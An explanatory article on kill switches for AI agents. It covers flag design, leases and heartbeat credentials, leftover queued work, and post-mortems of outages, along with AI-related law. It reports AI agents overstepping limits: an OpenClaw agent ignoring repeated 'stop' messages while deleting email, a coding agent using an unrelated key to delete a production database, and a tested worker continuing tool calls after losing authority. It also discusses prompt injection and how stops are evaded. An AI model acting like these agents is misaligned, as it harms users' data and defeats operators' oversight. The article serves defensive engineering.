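The last step often takes longest. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* recommends releasing in stages to limit the damage from a defect. According to Amazon's account of its process, quoted in Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, a typical release waits at least one hour after each single-machine stage, 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. Brooker (2022) explains that such caution is needed because the real world is stranger than any test programme, so new software will contain new flaws.

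A team can skip the waits in an emergency, but a fix written under pressure may cause a second incident. Rolling back to the previous version avoids writing a fix, but it is also a deployment. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, Amazon prepares for a rollback before every release, because an unprepared one could cause errors for customers. A rollback also helps only if the new version caused the problem, and a hostile email may work just as well on the previous version.

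### A value that running code reads

Developers release the code for a kill switch in advance. Before each model call and each tool call, the host reads a stored value, and if an operator has changed it from "run" to "stop", the host stops before making the call. Software engineers call this value a feature flag. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, compares long-lived kill switches to manually operated circuit breakers. In software, a circuit breaker is code that stops calling a service after too many failures. Hodgson adds that operations staff are unlikely to be happy if they have to release new code to flip such a flag.

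Suppose a large retailer runs 200 agents that each take ten actions a minute, or 2,000 a minute in total. All of them start doing harm at once, and staff need ten minutes to notice and decide to stop them.

| | Release that takes 45 minutes | Switch that takes 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Actions while people notice and decide | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Actions while the stop takes effect | 90,000 | 500 |
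| Total | 110,000 | 20,500 |

The switch prevents about four-fifths of the harm. Nearly all the remaining actions happen before anyone activates it. A switch that worked in one second would prevent only another 467 actions, while noticing the problem a minute earlier would prevent 2,000. Once a switch takes effect within seconds, the operator gains more from better alarms than from a faster switch.

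In an extreme case, a problem can go unnoticed for days. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells an online account of four research agents, two of which passed messages back and forth for eleven days. Every health check was normal, and nobody found the problem until someone opened a $47,000 invoice.

### The check in code

This pseudocode shows one way to build the switch:

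```
# On every host, in the background
every 5 seconds:
    try to read a new permit from the store
    if the store cannot be reached, keep the old permit

# A permit lists the current stops and expires after 60 seconds
function allowed(step):
    return now < permit.expiry and no stop in the permit covers step

# The agent's loop
repeat:
    if not allowed(model call):
        pass the task to an employee and end
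    reply = call_model(prompt)
    if reply is a final answer:
        end
    for each tool call in reply:
        if allowed(tool call): result = run(tool call)
        else: result = "tool unavailable"
        add result to prompt
```

Both checks are necessary. Without the first, a stopped agent could keep calling the model and adding to the bill. A model call can take half a minute, and if an operator stops the agent during that time, only the second check prevents the tool call in the reply from running.

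The hosts in this example poll the store, which means they read the current value at regular intervals. If 200 agents poll every five seconds at evenly spread times, they take about 83 more actions in total after the value changes. If they poll every 60 seconds, they take about 1,000.

Other delays can add to this. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), an engineer's post on tianpan.co, traces a typical change through a commercial flag service. Copying the value between regions takes one to three seconds, a cache may hold the old value for another 30 to 60 seconds, and many hosts poll only once a minute. In the worst case, these delays add up to about two minutes, long enough for 4,000 actions. Polling once a minute adds at most a minute, and half that on average, although the post calls the interval a one-minute "floor".

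The store can also push changes to the hosts over an open connection, which takes from milliseconds to a few seconds. A connection can break without the host noticing, so hosts that receive pushed changes should poll as a backup.

### When the store cannot be reached

The developers have to decide in advance what a host does if it cannot read the store.

| Rule | What the agents do | Main drawback |
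|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Continue with the last known setting | Nobody can stop them while the store is down |
| Fail closed | Stop at the first failed read | Every brief network fault interrupts service |
| Lease | Continue until the last permit expires, then stop | Nobody can stop them until it expires, and a longer fault interrupts service |

The pseudocode uses a lease. If the store fails for 20 minutes just as an operator tries to stop the 200 agents, they take up to 2,000 more actions with a 60-second lease and 40,000 if they fail open. An attacker has a reason to block access to the store only if the agents fail open or the lease is long. The store has to write the expiry time into the permit, or a cache could keep renewing an old permit.

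Kill switch code can fail open by accident. In the first of Hemingway's experiments, the agent stops only if the stored value is exactly "on", so it keeps running if the value is missing or an operator types "ON", even though the same post recommends failing closed.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, builds the lease into the credentials that agents use to log in to other services. A parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds and sends it to the worker agents under it. A service accepts a worker's request only if it includes a recent heartbeat, and it can check the age with its own clock, without contacting anyone. After the parent stops, a worker can continue for at most

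*W* + *Δ* + *ε*

where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *Δ* is the time between heartbeats and *ε* is the largest difference between the clocks. With values of 30, 10 and 1 seconds, the limit is 41 seconds.

In one test, Deochake shut down the parent of five workers. With ordinary one-hour access tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the next 44.7 seconds. At that rate they would have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. With a 20-second heartbeat limit, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then stopped. The 90-fold improvement claimed in the paper is for a 40-second limit compared with hour-long tokens. Compared with five-minute credentials, it would be 7.5-fold.

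A short lease stops agents sooner but produces more false stops. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten was lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when the maximum age was 30 seconds and 1.11% when it was 10 seconds. The shop can accept occasional false stops because its employees can answer emails. If an application's sudden stop could hurt someone, it may need a longer lease.

### Outside the model and beyond its credentials

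A line in the system prompt telling the assistant to stop when an administrator says so is not a kill switch, because the model may ignore it or follow a hostile instruction that contradicts it. Deochake instructed one worker to ignore authentication errors and keep making tool calls. With only application-level guardrails, the worker made 20 calls after losing its authority. With heartbeats, it still tried to continue, but all ten attempts failed.

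An instruction in the prompt can also stop the assistant when it should keep running. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who sent it, so any customer might be able to shut down the assistant by email. The paper concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass.

How far outside the agent the kill switch needs to be depends on what the agent can do. The shop's assistant cannot change the host's code, so a check in the host is reasonably safe. A coding agent can run commands and edit files, possibly including the file that contains the flag. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which analyses five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, identifies safeguards inside the agent's own process as a common weakness, because text that subverts the agent can subvert them too. For such an agent,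 the check belongs in a separate gateway that every call must pass through. Neither the agent nor any program it starts should have a password that gives it permission to change the flag.

Hemingway's example doesn't meet this standard, because it stores the flag in an environment variable. A program receives these variables when it starts, and while it runs, code inside the agent's process can change them but an operator outside it normally can't. The post recommends a shared database or a flag service for real use.

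### Degrees of stopping

Staff may hesitate to stop a whole application over one faulty tool. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* calls it disproportionate to take an entire agent offline because one feature misbehaves. The permit can therefore list narrower stops:

| What stops | When the shop might use it | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | `search_help` starts returning padded pages | Replies that need no help article |
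| All changes (read-only mode) | The assistant issues wrong refunds, and nobody knows why | Looking up orders and drafting replies for employees to send |
| One customer | A sender's emails keep triggering refused calls | Service for everyone else |
| One model | A new model version follows hidden instructions more often | The same work on the previous model |
| Everything | Private data is leaking and the cause is unknown | Employees answer the emails |

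Read-only mode has to block requests to outside sites as well as emails and refunds, because the agent in *Silent Egress* leaked keys just by requesting web pages.

If staff don't know the cause, they should start with the broadest stop and narrow it later. If staff at the retailer with 200 agents switched off one tool and took five minutes to find out that this was not enough, the agents would take another 10,000 actions in that time.

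Staff are also more likely to use a stop early if it is easy to reverse. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes an emergency stop, which requires a restart procedure, from an intervention, after which the system can resume immediately. The stops in the first four rows of the table can work as interventions, provided nothing has leaked.

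### What a flag leaves running

A kill-switch flag stops only code that reads it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels a task, revokes its access token and sees its process exit. But the task has already queued a message, and a worker on another machine can still act on it. The shop would need to handle several pieces of leftover work like this.

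| Still active | Why the flag misses it | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Queued jobs | A separate program picks them up later | A check when each job starts |
| Scheduled tasks | A timer starts a new process | The same check, and a list of all timers |
| Sub-agents | They may run on other machines with their own settings | Permits that cover the whole group |
| Calls in progress | They passed the check before the stop | A second check just before the action takes effect |
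| Credentials | Other services accept them without asking the host | Revocation at each service, and short lifetimes |

For queued jobs, the shop can borrow a numbering method from Zhu and Wang's design. Every job carries the number of the period in which it was created, and an operator who stops the assistant also raises the current number. The programs that carry out jobs then refuse any with an older number. Without this, a fraudulent refund waiting in the queue would go through as soon as the assistant restarted.

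Zhu and Wang tested an action that was already scheduled when the stop came. It went ahead in two runs where they only cancelled the task, and in one where they only withdrew the authority behind it. It failed in two runs where the service carrying out the action also refused anything under the old authority. These are constructed cases, so they show that actions can still happen after a stop, but not how often.

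*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether cancelling a run stops tool calls already in progress in six open-source agent frameworks. The test programs were small and used no language model. In every framework, at least one kind of tool call still took effect after the program received confirmation that the run was cancelled. A common cause was a tool running on a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt.

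All five frameworks that can pause for approval before a tool runs had a similar gap. If a step contained two actions and only one needed approval, the other ran during the pause. The shop's assistant might tell a customer that an $80 refund is on its way while an employee is still deciding whether to approve it. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the five, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did. A stop that takes effect between steps therefore doesn't prevent the other actions in the current step from running.

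Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action has to pass through immediately before it takes effect. The program refuses late actions from cancelled runs and adds about a millisecond to each action. It blocked every failure found in the tests. However, it protects only actions that go through it, and it cannot recall a sent email.

A stop can appear to have worked without reaching every machine. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) sent two relay servers an order withdrawing an agent's authority. Each server was responsible for four gateways, but the researchers had cut one server off from its gateways. Both servers stored the order and reported success, yet 112 of 225 tool calls still took effect in every round. These were the calls assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so the share reflects the experiment's set-up and is not an estimate of how often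 stops fail. Operators should therefore look for confirmation from each gateway and check that harmful actions have stopped. A lease would have helped here too, because the cut-off gateways could not have renewed their permission.

An attacker can still use an agent's credentials after the agent has been stopped. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the services that accept an agent's token typically have no direct channel back to whoever issued it, so the token may remain valid long after conditions have changed. A flag in METR's own software would not have stopped whoever stole its API key. The shop's stop procedure should include revoking the assistant's keys for the model, the email service and the payment company. This is much easier if no other program shares those keys. AWS lists shared keys with no defined way to revoke them as a common problem.

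Commercial kill switches cover different parts of this list. According to Okta's documentation, administrators of its login management service must disable three separate things by hand to stop an agent from obtaining new tokens. A tool call that uses an existing token may still work. In November, the security company CrowdStrike launched a switch that uses a gateway to cut off an agent's access to its models. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that controls over devices, identities and browsers are still in development. Salesforce's MuleSoft says its product blocks the credentials an agent needs and that the stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Buyers should test such claims on their own agents.

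### Who stops it, and what can stop it automatically

The employee on duty should be able to stop the assistant without asking a manager, because harm continues during the wait for permission. Restarting is less urgent and can require a second person. Each operator should have a personal login, so that an outsider cannot shut down the service and the log shows who acted and why. (The next section covers legal orders to stop, and emergency stops that failed.)

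An automatic trigger can save most of the ten minutes that people need. If one stopped the retailer's agents a minute after the problem began, the total would be about 2,500 actions instead of 20,500. The engineer's post on tianpan.co recommends triggers based on the number of actions, the error rate and the cost per session. The shop could also trigger the switch when the tool allowlist refuses a series of calls, or when an outgoing email contains a planted order. Some products leave the decision to people. Okta's switch never triggers automatically, and MuleSoft's documentation describes a procedure in which a person reviews a flagged agent before quarantining it.

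*Optional Traps* (2026) tested an automatic trigger on a group of attacking agents. A server offered them a planted credential and cut off any agent that used it. Three agents used it and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the server offered it. The server denied their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access. In another run, the trigger cut off a legitimate agent that already had the correct key but found the planted one and used that instead.

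False alarms do little harm if the fallback works. A false alarm that stops the shop's assistant for 15 minutes delays about 21 emails. But attackers can trigger false alarms deliberately, and if one suspicious email could stop the whole assistant, anyone could shut it down. An automatic trigger should usually block only the sender or tool involved at first, and stop everything only if the problem continues elsewhere.

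After a pause, the usual circuit breaker automatically lets one trial call through, and if that call succeeds, it allows the rest. This works for a service that has crashed, but a hostile help page can pass the trial by returning a normal article. A stop prompted by a suspected attack should stay in force until a person has investigated.

### Rehearsal, fallback and restart

A kill switch, unlike a budget or an allowlist, does nothing on a normal day, so its faults can go unnoticed. Kelly, writing for a company that sells controls for agents, gives the example of a login system change that makes revocation requests fail with an error message nobody reads.

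The engineer's post recommends a rehearsal every quarter. Staff flip the switch in a test system or at a quiet time and measure the time from the flip to the agent's last request. They write the result into the emergency instructions, along with what to do if the agent is still running after that time. If the switch took 12 seconds last quarter and takes 47 this quarter, there is a new delay. The shop should include a queued job, a scheduled task and a slow tool call in the rehearsal, since a test with idle agents would miss all three.

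Customers need a fallback while the assistant is off. AWS warns against disabling a feature without planning a replacement or telling users, and advises testing fallbacks as carefully as the main software. The shop's host can send each customer a fixed message saying that an employee will reply, and queue the email for staff. The message should not come from the model. AWS also suggests an alarm for when an agent uses its fallbacks unusually often, which may reveal a fault that nobody has reported.

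Before restarting, staff should find the cause, replace any credentials that may have leaked and review the jobs left in the queue. They also need to keep the logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states for an agent, so that nobody confuses withdrawing its access with deleting its records. Meanwhile, developers can prepare the permanent fix and release it at the normal pace.

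The developers can then use the flag to bring the assistant back in stages. It might start by drafting replies for employees to send, then answer a small group of customers on its own. Hodgson describes a test group of 1% of users, chosen at random, who keep the feature while the team compares them with everyone else. For the shop, 1% is only about 20 emails a day. If a fault affects one email in 1,000, the chance of seeing it in 20 emails is about 2%, so the developers should first replay the emails from the incident in a copy of the system.

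The backlog needs similar care. After a three-hour stop, about 250 emails may be waiting. If the assistant processes them all at once, spending could rise fast enough to trigger the switch again.

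## Post-mortems of emergency stops, and who may order one

The most detailed public accounts of emergency stops come from ordinary software, where regulators and companies have reconstructed failures minute by minute. The first three cases below did not involve language models, but the problems that slowed staff could just as easily affect the shop's assistant.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a switch

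Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its automatic order router made unintended stock trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

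The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded and signalled Power Peg to stop, but did not retest the function. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had activated Power Peg.

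| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From July 27 | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and no colleague checks. |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Orders with the reused flag activate Power Peg on the eighth server, which keeps trading after it has filled them. Senior staff see positions piling up. |
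| Next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which then run Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 | The trading stops after 4 million trades in 154 stocks. |

Rolling back the new code failed because the earlier version was the dangerous one. Incoming orders still had the flag, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg. The SEC found that the rollback made the problem worse but did not estimate how much it added to the loss.

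A switch that stopped the router from sending any orders would have worked with either version, and staff could have used it before they knew the cause. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so if it had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

An automatic limit could have acted even sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but had not connected it to the router, and the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Like the cloud budgets that only send a warning, Knight's limit did not stop the activity, and it sent no warning either. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because it already had them for some strategies of one trading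 group.

The technical staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the SEC said they needed them. The shop could write a one-sentence rule that if the assistant may be leaking private data, the employee on duty stops it first and investigates afterwards.

Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders.

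### Google Cloud: a button that took 40 minutes

Google had prepared a switch before its outage of June 12, 2025. Its incident report, which its customer Ventrata republished in full as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), calls the switch a "red-button".

The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to a Google Cloud service is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google added a new quota check to it on May 29 and released the code region by region. The staged release did not reveal the fault because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. Two weeks later, someone added such a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere.

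| Minutes after the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | Engineers are investigating. |
| 10 | They know the cause and are putting the red button in place. |
| 25 | The button is ready to roll out. |
| 40 | The rollout is complete, and smaller regions start to recover. |
| About 60 | Google posts its first public notice, because the outage had also taken down its status page. |
| Up to 160 | The large us-central1 region has fully recovered. |

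Engineers found the cause in ten minutes but took another 30 minutes to get the button to every region. The report does not explain the delay, but its wording suggests that they had to install something rather than change a setting the running code already read. The bad policy had spread within seconds, and an operator who can change an application's behaviour everywhere that quickly should be able to stop it just as quickly.

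Recovery took the last two hours. In the larger regions, Service Control's many copies restarted together and overloaded the database they all depended on. The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before retrying, and waits longer after each failure. Service Control lacked it, so engineers had to slow the restarts themselves. The shop would face a small version of this problem with its backlog of 250 emails.

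Google has promised to make Service Control fail open. That is reasonable for a quota check, because a short period without quotas does less harm than a worldwide outage. The shop's tool allowlist should still fail closed.

Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost their alarms along with their applications. The shop should keep the alarms for its assistant with a different provider.

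### Cloudflare: the switch that caused the outage

Cloudflare delivers web pages for other companies and filters out attacks on their sites. According to Cloudflare (2025), its own kill switch triggered an outage on December 5, 2025, in which websites accounting for about 28% of its web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

Cloudflare staff were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To do this, they needed Cloudflare's filter to examine larger requests, which an internal testing tool could not handle. The tool had no effect on customers, so staff decided to turn it off with a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving filter rules quickly. They followed the standard procedure for using the switch.

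- At 08:47 UTC they made the change, and within a minute it had reached the whole network.
- At 08:50 automated alerts led staff to declare an incident.
- At 09:11 they reversed the change.
- At 09:12 all traffic was back to normal.

Cloudflare had used the switch successfully before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule. Later code then looked for the results that an "execute" rule produces, found nothing and failed. This error had been in the code for years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a software engineering blog post, describes Cloudflare as harmed by a system designed to improve reliability.

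The shop's switch could fail in the same way. If an operator turns off `issue_refund`, the host returns "tool unavailable" to the model. But if another part of the host then looks for a refund number, the whole assistant might crash. A rehearsal therefore has to turn off each tool separately, as well as the whole assistant.

Cloudflare also used an emergency method to turn off a testing tool that was not affecting customers. Since there was no emergency, staff could have turned it off on a few machines first. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a 2026 account of the improvements it made afterwards, reports that most configuration changes now roll out gradually and are reversed automatically if something goes wrong. The new system can also handle flags like the one involved in December.

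Gradual rollout slows a real emergency stop, but a short trial adds little delay. At the retailer with 200 agents from the previous section, trying a stop on one machine for 30 seconds before applying it everywhere would allow about 1,000 more harmful actions. That is worth accepting for a type of stop that nobody has tried. Staff can skip the trial for a type they rehearsed last month.

Cloudflare also found that a large outage could lock out the people who have to fix it, because staff log in to internal systems through Cloudflare's own products. Only a handful of employees had a way around this. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it in a drill on April 7, 2026.

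### An agent that ignored "stop"

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked hers to suggest what to delete from her inbox. In posts quoted by Willison, she says she told it not to act until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses older text to make room in the context window, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

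The agent began clearing out old email. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, and one of its commands contained a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, Yue stopped it by running to the Mac mini where it was installed and killing its processes. Tom's Hardware writes that the agent started wiping the inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails.

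Yue's messages were only requests to the model. Killing the processes worked, but she had to reach the computer first. A kill-switch flag that she could change from her phone would have stopped the agent at its next action. A tool allowlist that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have been better still, because the agent could then have lost her instruction without doing any harm.

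### A database gone in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on Friday, April 24, 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login failed. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

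The agent searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent then sent a single request that deleted the live customer database within nine seconds. The backups Crane could see were also gone, and the most recent one he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of.

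Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when he did not know whether Railway could recover the data. Railway later recovered all of it, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's account, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway also kept backups at another site, although the deletion had made backups appear unavailable to the customer.

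Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway keys can be restricted. Crane complains that every key has full authority. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including keys for a single project, but admits that the easiest way to create a key gave it more access than the work required.

No human stop could have prevented the deletion, because even with an instant switch, someone would have had to notice the request and react within nine seconds, and Crane had no reason to be watching a routine task. A cost budget would not have helped either, because the agent needed only one cheap call. Of the four controls, only a tool allowlist could have stopped the deletion, by preventing the agent from contacting Railway's systems. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach would also have worked.

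Railway responded by making deletions reversible. Its website already delayed them by 48 hours, and Railway extended that delay to requests sent directly by software, which had taken effect at once. An operator who notices a deletion the next morning can now cancel it, whether or not the agent is still running. The shop could likewise hold each refund for a few hours before sending the money, but this approach would not work for leaked private data.

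People can be slow to respond even when a warning comes quickly. OpenAI reportedly disclosed in September 2026 that a warning came within 15 minutes, but a training run continued for another two and a half hours.

### Do kill switches contain incidents?

Cases like PocketOS have led some critics to dismiss kill switches. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, argues that the kill switch is no longer viable but that containment still is. There are three main arguments against relying on a switch, and the cases support them to different degrees.

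Sometimes the harm is already done by the time anyone acts, as at PocketOS. In other cases, an emergency stop can still limit it. At Knight, staff saw the problem within moments of the market opening, but the harm continued for 45 minutes. Yue's agent would have deleted more if she had not killed it.

Critics also argue that copies of an AI system can survive a shutdown. None of the five cases involved an AI system that copied itself, so they offer no direct evidence. Knight does show that an organisation can be wrong about which software it is running, since nobody there knew that the eighth server still had the old code. The shop's assistant cannot copy itself, because its four tools do not let it run programs and the model is on the provider's machines. The argument is much stronger for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and its developer can't switch off copies on other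 people's computers.

The remaining argument is that a shutdown harms people who depend on the system. Cloudflare's outage is strong evidence for this, because a stop aimed at one internal tool broke a large share of the company's traffic. Google's outage is evidence against it, because its red button turned off a single faulty check and restored service for everyone. The outcomes differed mostly because of how well each switch isolated the part it stopped, which a company can test in advance.

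The critics are therefore right that a kill switch is a poor defence on its own. Smith's preference for containment is compatible with also having a switch, because containment limits what an agent can do before anyone reacts, and the switch limits how long it can continue.

### Who can stop what

The shop controls its own host, but other companies run the model, the network and the computers underneath. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides possible stops into levels by where they act. It calls whoever has technical control of a switch the "intervention owner" and notes that this may not be the AI system's developer or owner.

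Each level offers narrow and broad stops. The network and hardware examples in this table are from the article, and the rest apply the same approach to the shop.

| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Turn off `issue_refund` | Turn off the whole assistant | The shop |
| Access to the model | Revoke the assistant's key | Withdraw the model from all customers | The shop for its own key; the provider for everyone else |
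| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses | The shop on its own network; internet and cloud companies elsewhere |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | The company that runs the data centre |

The shop can use all the stops it is likely to need for its own assistant, and these are also the least disruptive. At the hardware level, it could not ask the provider to stop the right chip, because a provider's chips usually serve many customers at once.

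Different incidents require different levels of emergency stop. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that restricting access or blocking an address could stop a criminal misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops and cooperation between companies.

Whoever orders a stop has to find out where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop and how to check that it worked. The PocketOS case shows why it matters who has control. Crane could have shut down Cursor, but only Railway could recover the data, and he contacted its chief executive through a public post on X. An operator should keep emergency contacts for its model provider, cloud host and payment company, and should test them before an incident.

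### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee their use can intervene or interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit decisions and education. Once interrupted, the system must come to a halt in a safe state. This matters because an abrupt stop may itself be dangerous, for example in a machine that is holding something up.

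A support assistant for a kettle shop would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not require it to have a switch. The Act originally applied the rule to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A company that supplies a high-risk system should check which date now applies.

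In the United States, the recent initiatives concern mainly the developers of powerful models. On September 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list it among recent proposals, along with several bills in Congress. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes three bills from the House of Representatives:

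- The AI Kill Switch Act, from late July, would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems that risk causing catastrophic damage.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents.
- The AI Emergency Button Act, introduced on September 24 by the Republican Tom Kean Jr, aims to keep humans in control of complex AI systems.

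The first two have sponsors from both parties. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill-switch requirements as proposals. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Should a government be able to order a stop?

A law can require operators to have a switch, and it can also let officials order its use. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, some of the US proposals would give officials that power. This is a much larger step, because it takes the decision away from the people who know the system and bear the losses when it stops.

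The best argument for government orders is that an operator may not bear most of the harm. While Knight's router was out of control, its trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, and other investors got worse or better prices as a result. Knight had a strong reason to stop because it was losing millions of dollars a minute, but a company profiting from a harmful system might hesitate. Officials could also coordinate a stop when an incident involves several companies and none of them can see all of it.

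However, a government order would probably have come too late in these incidents. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, Yue stopped her agent within minutes, and the worst of the other three incidents was over in 25 to 45 minutes. In that time, an official would have had to learn of the incident, identify the right switch and reach its owner. Government orders make more sense for incidents that last for days, such as an escaped agent or a criminal campaign that uses a commercial model.

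An order may also do more damage than the incident. Cloudflare's staff knew their network and followed their procedure, but still caused an outage. Officials would know less, and under pressure they might choose a broad stop to be safe. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. If officials could stop the system directly instead of asking the company to do it, an attacker who stole their access could use the switch to cause an outage. A government could also misuse the switch against a company it disliked.

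These objections apply much less to a law that requires operators to have their own switch and test it. American stockbrokers were already under a similar rule when Knight's router failed. Since 2011 the SEC had required them to have automatic controls that block orders beyond preset limits, review the controls every year and have the chief executive certify them. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate five months before the failure. But in its first review, the firm mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A rule for AI systems would do more good if it required a live demonstration, in which staff stop the running system while an inspector measures how long it takes.

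If governments gain the power to order stops, they should have to use the narrowest one likely to work, set an expiry date and publish their reasons afterwards. Even with these limits, an order against the company behind the shop's model could disable the assistant for weeks, though the shop had done nothing wrong. Employees can handle the emails for a few hours, but 2,000 a day would soon overwhelm them. The shop should therefore have a second provider's model ready and run its injection tests on that model in advance.
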